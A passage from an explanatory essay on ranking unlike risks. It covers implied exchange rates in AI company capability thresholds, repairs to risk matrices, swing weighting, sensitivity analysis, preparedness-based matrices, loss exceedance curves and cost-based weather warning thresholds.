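Separate capability thresholds still imply an exchange rate between different harms. Suppose a company's biology threshold in effect allows a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and its hacking threshold allows a 1 in 100 chance a year of $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year from the first and $100 million a year from the second. Judged by expected loss, the two thresholds are equally strict only if a death counts as $10 million. A company that never estimated these risks could easily spend too much on one danger and too little on the other.

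Some definitions of catastrophe imply an exchange rate between casualties and economic damage. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, which implies roughly $100 million per victim. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, passed the same year, sets its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Those thresholds imply $20 million per victim. The rate at the top boundary of the Delphi scale is a thousandth of OpenAI's.

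Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. They recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Risk thresholds can also divide risks into tiers, as in the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI company could refuse to release a model in the top tier and notify its board or a regulator before releasing one in the middle tier.

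Koessler and colleagues name three value judgements involved in setting the limits: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be about uncertainty. Copying another industry's limits would not settle any of these, because the yearly likelihood that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Maritime regulators used company revenue to estimate benefits. If AI regulators did the same, a company could expose the public to more danger just because its product sold well.

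The number of thresholds also affects the total risk allowed. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company that sets ten separate limits, each as high as another company's single limit, could accept ten times as much risk in total.

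The ranking also depends on which harms are included. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, counting only the direct effects of developing, releasing or using a model. This would cover attacks by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to it. A company that followed this rule would therefore leave out inequality and unemployment, one of the five risks that the Delphi experts still gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe after mitigations.

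Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. The researchers regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. The Delphi results also support involving regulators. The experts judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, so a company that sets its own limit is mostly deciding how much danger other people should face.

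## Ways to rank risks with the judgements in view

Anyone who ranks unlike risks, whether an AI company or a flood agency, must set exchange rates between harms and decide how heavily to weigh consequence against likelihood. No method removes these choices, but some make them easier to see and others pass them to whoever sets the budget. The table compares the main methods.

| Remedy | Judgement it makes visible | Judgement it leaves to someone else | Main cost |
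|---|---|---|---|
| A separate matrix for each kind of harm | Consequence weight for that harm | Exchange rates between harms | No overall order |
| Published exchange rates and weights | Both | Who should choose them | Public argument |
| Colours based on an equal-risk line | Consequence weight and the cut-off for action | Exchange rates | Numerical estimates |
| Uncertainty shown on the plot | Quality of the evidence | How cautious to be | A crowded chart |
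| Swing weighting (valuing the removal of each harm) | Exchange rates | Consequence weight | Hours of a panel's time |
| Sensitivity analysis (repeating the ranking with other weights) | Which disagreements matter | Whose weights win | A less simple answer |
| Vulnerability in place of likelihood | How ready an organisation is | How much likelihood counts | Poorer guidance on spending |
| Quantified loss estimates | The tolerable chance of each size of loss | Exchange rates | Data and modelling |
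| Warning thresholds based on the cost of errors | How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Whose costs count | Forecasts of probability |

### Repairs to the matrix

The simplest fix is to rate different kinds of harm on separate scales. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, advise separate diagrams for injuries and deaths, financial loss, and environmental damage. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts a single matrix for all these harms if analysts can express them in common terms, such as money.

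With a separate diagram for each kind of harm, nobody has to set an exchange rate between harms until someone has to divide a budget. Suppose a port's three diagrams each have one red risk (a crane collapse, a fraud and a fuel spill) and the port can afford to treat two. Whoever leaves one out has compared the harms, probably without recording how, but has at least seen the harms themselves instead of a merged level. A storm that is yellow on all three diagrams may also deserve money before a fraud that is red on one, and no single diagram can show that. Talbot thinks a matrix with only one category of consequence is of limited use, and prefers to rate every category and keep the highest rating. This is the worst-harm rule again, and it needs exchange rates between harms.

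Designers who keep a single matrix can print its value judgements underneath. For the UK's National Risk Register, the note could list the deaths and financial losses that share each boundary, such as 40 deaths and £100 million, and the different consequence weights that the matrix's diagonals imply for deaths and for money. The note would take little work to produce, but ministers would have to defend it. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a select committee report on how the government handles national risks, found that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily" and that fear of criticism can be a reason. The committee was discussing risk plans, but the same fear could easily stop the government from publishing the financial losses it treats as equivalent to deaths.

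A third repair is to choose the consequence weight before colouring the grid. Goerlandt and Reniers report that in 2015 the Danish safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm recommended colours that always become more severe as consequence and likelihood increase, logarithmic scales, and continuous diagrams in place of cells. Managers need only a weight and one point to draw the boundary of the red area on such a diagram. If they decide that a risk of one death becomes red at a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 a year, the yearly limit for c deaths is 0.001 / c^a, where a is the weight.

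| Deaths | Limit if a = 1 | Limit if a = 1.2 | Limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Each risk is a point above or below the line, so the widths of the bands and the numbering of the levels no longer affect the ranking. Distance from the line also separates risks that would tie in a grid. If the organisation still wants cells, it needs a rule for those that the line crosses, such as colouring each by its most dangerous corner. However, raters have to supply figures instead of words like "likely", and the figures may look more certain than they are.

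Goerlandt and Reniers compare ways to show uncertainty on the diagram. Duijm draws a box around each risk to show the range of likelihoods and consequences it might have. In a bubble diagram, a larger bubble means weaker evidence. Analysts set the bubble's size with a scheme that covers four kinds of evidence: data, models, expert judgement and assumptions. Goerlandt and Reniers checked all 16 combinations of good and poor evidence across the four kinds. Under the scheme's original wording, 14 of them could count as either medium or high uncertainty. Under a later wording, all 14 were medium, so the ratings did not distinguish between them.

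Their own design gives each kind of evidence its own traffic light, and can show separate lights for likelihood and consequence. The decision maker can then judge the overall strength of the evidence, which matters because some people trust models more than experts and others trust experts more.

Showing the uncertainty on the diagram also removes one reason for raising the consequence weight, because readers can see the doubt about a likelihood directly. The organisation still needs a rule for boxes that cross the line. Suppose an accident would kill 10 people and its likelihood is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. At a = 1.2, the line passes through the box at 1 in 16,000. A manager who acts on the top of the box is more cautious than one who acts on the middle, and a better diagram can't show which of them is right. A crowded diagram may also confuse people, since many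 participants in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* misjudged even a plain one.

### Swing weighting

Separate diagrams do not show how to compare the harms. Swing weighting compares them by asking people how much they value a specific change in each harm. The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends it because it accounts for the size of the difference between the best and worst options on each criterion.

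The safety board whose majority votes formed a cycle can serve as an example. Its three accidents were equally likely. A factory explosion would kill 40 people and cost £50 million. A river spill would kill 5, destroy 300 hectares of wetland and cost £10 million. A power failure would kill 1, destroy 20 hectares and cost £400 million. Each member of the board would do the following:

1. Write down the range of each harm, from none to the worst among the accidents: 40 deaths, 300 hectares and £400 million.
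2. Imagine an accident with all three harms at their worst, choose the one harm they would most like to remove completely, and give that change 100 points.
3. Give points to the removal of each other harm in proportion to how much they value it compared with the first.
4. Divide each number by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Score each accident's harms as a share of the range, multiply by the weights and add the results.

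The doctor gives 100 points to removing the 40 deaths and 50 each to removing the wetland damage and the financial loss, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The explosion would cause all of the deaths, none of the wetland damage and an eighth of the financial loss, so it scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.53.

| Member | Points for deaths, wetland, money | Implied value per death | Explosion | Spill | Power failure |
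|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 100, 50, 50 | £20 million | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Ecologist | 60, 100, 40 | £15 million | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Accountant | 25, 25, 100 | £2.5 million | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Members can check their own answers by comparing the implied values with official ones. The accountant's is close to the official British value of a statistical life, and the doctor's is well above the American one. Either might want to change their points after seeing the comparison.

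The cycle has also disappeared. The explosion now beats each of the other accidents by two votes to one, because members who had ranked the accidents by a single harm now give some weight to all three harms. The cycle could return if members gave different answers, since the board still disagrees about two exchange rates.

The weights are valid only for the ranges in the first step. Suppose the board adds a cyber-attack that would cost £4 billion. If the doctor leaves the points unchanged, the implied value per death rises from £20 million to £200 million, even though the doctor's views about deaths and money haven't changed. The board has to ask the questions again whenever a new risk extends a range.

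Scoring each harm as a share of its range counts the fortieth death the same as the first. A member who disagrees can adjust the scale so that later deaths count for more, but that requires a separate judgement about large accidents. Swing weighting also doesn't work for someone who refuses to trade a right against money at any rate.

### Sensitivity analysis

The board now has three sets of weights and three different rankings. It could average the weights, but reporting how the rankings differ is more informative. The explosion is first or second for every member. The spill and the power failure are each first for one member and last for at least one other. If the board can afford to prevent two accidents, it can therefore choose the explosion as one of them without settling the members' disagreement about values.

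If the members can afford to address only one risk, they need to know where the ranking changes. If the doctor's points for deaths and wetland stay the same, the power failure overtakes the explosion when removing the £400 million loss gets about 108 points instead of 50, which corresponds to a value of £9.3 million per death. The power failure ranks first at the British official value, and the explosion ranks first at the American value of about £11 million. The members can now debate the value per death instead of three separate rankings.

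An analyst can use the same method to find the consequence weight at which two risks swap ranks. For the earlier risks A and B, that weight was about 1.11, so if everyone on a panel wants a weight between 1.2 and 1.5, their disagreement doesn't affect which of the two ranks first.

These results depend on testing weights that people actually hold. If an analyst moved the doctor's 50 points up and down by 10 per cent, the explosion would always rank first. The analyst might then call the ranking robust, although the accountant would reject it. The British guidance describes working through the trade-offs with subject experts and decision makers. People who live near the factory or the river may hold weights outside that group's range, so the panel should include them too.

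The percentage of runs in which a risk came first depends on which weights the analyst chose to run, and it is not a probability or a vote. Thorough tests can also go unused, as the Dutch ones mostly did. A list of the risks that stay near the top, with the turning point for each of the others, would be short enough for a minister to read.

### Vulnerability in place of likelihood

Other reformers have focused on likelihood. The Lords committee concluded in 2021 that the government's assessment was biased against unlikely disasters with severe effects, and that scoring likelihood and impact might give false confidence about priorities. The committee's chair complained in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that the old approach had left out how vulnerable the country was to each risk.

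The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the academy's review of the government's method, proposes basing decisions on impact and preparedness, with less focus on likelihood. Its matrix has impact on one axis and preparedness on the other. Preparedness covers prevention, mitigation, response and recovery, so a low score means the country is still vulnerable. A risk with high impact and low preparedness gets attention first, and it moves across the matrix as plans improve. The academy tried the approach on a flood scenario with a range of stakeholders, including people from the environment department and the Environment Agency.

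Covid-19 is a good argument for the preparedness axis. The Lords committee notes that the government had classed a pandemic as a top-tier security risk for a decade, yet the country was not ready. Moving the pandemic to a higher cell of the matrix would have changed nothing, whereas a poor preparedness score might have shown that the country was unprepared. But preparedness is hard to score too. The Global Health Security Index, which the academy suggests as a possible model, ranked the United States first and the UK second in its 2019 edition, published months before the pandemic.

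However, likelihood no longer affects the ranking, as with the vulnerability axis suggested for AI companies. Suppose two disasters would each kill 1,000 people and the country is equally unprepared for both, but one has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year and the other a 1 in 20,000 chance. A plan that halves the deaths would prevent 25 expected deaths a year in the first case and 0.025 in the second, so a government that splits its money evenly between them would prevent only slightly more than half the expected deaths it could.

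The academy would still use likelihood for frequent events with good records, such as natural hazards, and for risks where response capacity cannot grow quickly. Likelihood could be shown on the matrix or beside it, though the academy did not investigate how. The academy also wants a "least-regrets" approach to balance likely, smaller emergencies against rare, larger ones. To do this, someone would still have to choose how much weight to give consequence, but without a scale that shows what they chose.

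The proposal works best for consequences that many emergencies share. If five unrelated hazards each have a 1 in 100 chance a year of cutting off a city's power, the chance that at least one will do so is about 5 per cent. Generators help in every case, so planners can justify buying them without knowing which hazard is the most likely, though they still need a rough idea of the total chance of a power cut.

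### Whether to abandon matrices

Some critics would replace the matrix entirely. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, who could find no published scientific evidence that matrices improve decisions. They put the burden of proof on those who recommend matrices. They also object that a matrix whose top level starts at $20 million treats a loss of that size like one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout.

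Small changes in a rating can also change costs a lot. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* describes the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, which grades each hazard by adding up its ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. A borderline rating that moves a hazard from grade D to grade C can halve the cost of developing the part.

In that paper's alternative, analysts estimate a range for each likelihood and loss, then simulate thousands of years to see how often the total loss reaches each amount. The results form a loss exceedance curve. Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance a year of losing £5 million and, independently, a 2 per cent chance of losing £50 million. Its chance of losing at least £5 million is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8 per cent, and its chance of losing at least £50 million is 2 per cent. Managers then compare the curve with their risk appetite,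 the highest chance of each loss that they will accept. If they accept 15 per cent for £5 million and 1 per cent for £50 million, the firm exceeds its risk appetite only at £50 million.

This removes the artefacts of bands and scores, but not the value judgements. The paper calls the risk appetite an arbitrary threshold. In the example, the accepted chance falls by a factor of 15 as the loss grows tenfold, which implies a consequence weight of about 1.2. If managers accepted a 2.5 per cent chance of a £50 million loss, the weight would be about 0.8 and the same firm would pass. The curve is the financial version of an F–N curve, so Evans and Verlander's objection can apply to it too. Two divisions that each exceed their limits may pass when the firm merges them and adds the limits together.

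The analyst also still has to set exchange rates between harms, because putting a fatal accident on the curve requires a price for the deaths. A separate curve for deaths avoids this, but managers must then decide what to do when a project improves one curve and worsens the other. Thomas and colleagues define risk as consequence multiplied by probability, usually in money, so they assume a consequence weight of 1 when they judge whether a ranking is correct.

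These works also offer little evidence that quantified methods lead to better decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* mentions a quantitative tool that its research group was developing and planned to release once there was enough evidence that the mathematics was correct. The paper acknowledges that any method can leave out an important factor and that it may take years to learn whether an estimate was good.

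Talbot defends matrices because they can keep people in a workshop on the subject and provoke a discussion that is sometimes worth more than the rating. Talbot, whose page also promotes risk-assessment software, recommends using them with precise definitions of each risk and an estimate of what each treatment would cost and achieve. Talbot also doubts that figures are always available or stay valid. Insurers can estimate how many houses in a city will burn but not whether a particular house will, and a new rule on smoke detectors can suddenly make ten years of fire records useless.

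Critics reply that a good discussion can make people feel they have achieved something when the risk is unchanged. They may be right, but neither side offers a test. Still, if discussion is the purpose, the matrix doesn't need colours. A team could plot its risks on two unlabelled logarithmic axes, argue about where they belong, and only then draw a line. Goerlandt and Reniers similarly intend their diagrams to display an analysis, not to replace one.

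### A coherent matrix for weather warnings

Weather forecasters have a practical reason to keep the matrix, because they must turn a forecast into a yellow, orange or red warning within hours. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose rules that make these warnings consistent.

In their framework, severity categories are nested, so "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme weather. The forecaster estimates the probability of each category, marks the matching cell in each column, and issues the highest warning among those cells. In their example of heavy rain in Sydney, the categories start at 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in a day. A forecaster who sees a 66 per cent chance of more than 100 millimetres marks "likely" in the first column, does the same for the other two, and issues an orange warning.

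Nesting the categories prevents a fault similar to accident splitting. Suppose a yellow warning requires a 10 per cent chance, and the forecast is a 9 per cent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. With separate categories, none reaches 10 per cent, so nobody gets a warning. Yet a forecast with an 11 per cent chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would produce one. With nested categories, the first forecast counts as a 27 per cent chance of moderate rain or worse, which is enough for a warning.

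The warning level must also never fall when severity or probability rises, and the lowest row and column must never produce a warning. By contrast, the UK Met Office's printed matrix has yellow warning cells in its lowest row. Taken literally, these would mean a permanent warning, but the Met Office doesn't use the matrix that way.

The value judgements enter when the service sets its probability thresholds. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs f, warning is the better choice when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, so the threshold is f / (f + m). Taggart and Wilke illustrate this with an imaginary town on a river:

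| River height | What happens | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 metres | A low causeway floods | Equal | 50% | Yellow |
| Over 4 metres | The primary school has to close | 3 times | 25% | Orange |
| Over 6 metres | Water cuts off a third of the town | 4 times | 20% | Red |

These thresholds account for the downsides of acting, which an ordinary matrix leaves out. A 6-metre flood is far worse than a 4-metre one, yet the threshold falls only from 25 to 20 per cent, because a needless evacuation is also far worse than a needless school closure. People may also find it easier to compare two mistakes than to choose a consequence weight.

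People will give different answers. A parent who loses a day's pay when the school closes may think a miss and a false alarm equally bad and want a threshold of 50 per cent. A parent whose child uses a wheelchair may think a miss nine times as bad and want 10 per cent. The town can issue only one public warning, so its threshold will suit some people better than others. Taggart and Wilke want services to consult different groups of users and call for research on how best to do it.

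This framework still relies on exchange rates. One of its examples counts an event as moderate if hailstones reach 20 millimetres or gusts reach 25 metres a second. That treats the two thresholds as equally serious, as any shared consequence scale would.

The framework separates the forecast from the judgement about caution. Taggart and Wilke devised a score that, on average, is best for forecasters who report their true probabilities and follow the thresholds. In a simulation of a million forecasts, a forecaster who followed the rules scored better than two others who had the same information but applied stricter or looser thresholds of their own. A forecaster who prefers to play safe therefore can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating the probabilities.

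The score also needs weights for how much each type of warning matters. In the imaginary town, getting the red warning right counts ten times as much as getting the yellow one right. Taggart and Wilke applied the method to real forecasts for Tropical Cyclone Jasper in 2023, using records from 177 rain gauges. Changing the weights changed which forecasting system scored best. They therefore say a service should fix its weights before it evaluates anyone, and should not adjust them to get the ranking it wants.

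Checking forecasts requires frequent events that someone can measure. A weather service can compare its warnings with rainfall many times a year, but a government that estimates the chance of a pandemic or a nuclear accident may wait decades for a single event to compare with its estimate.
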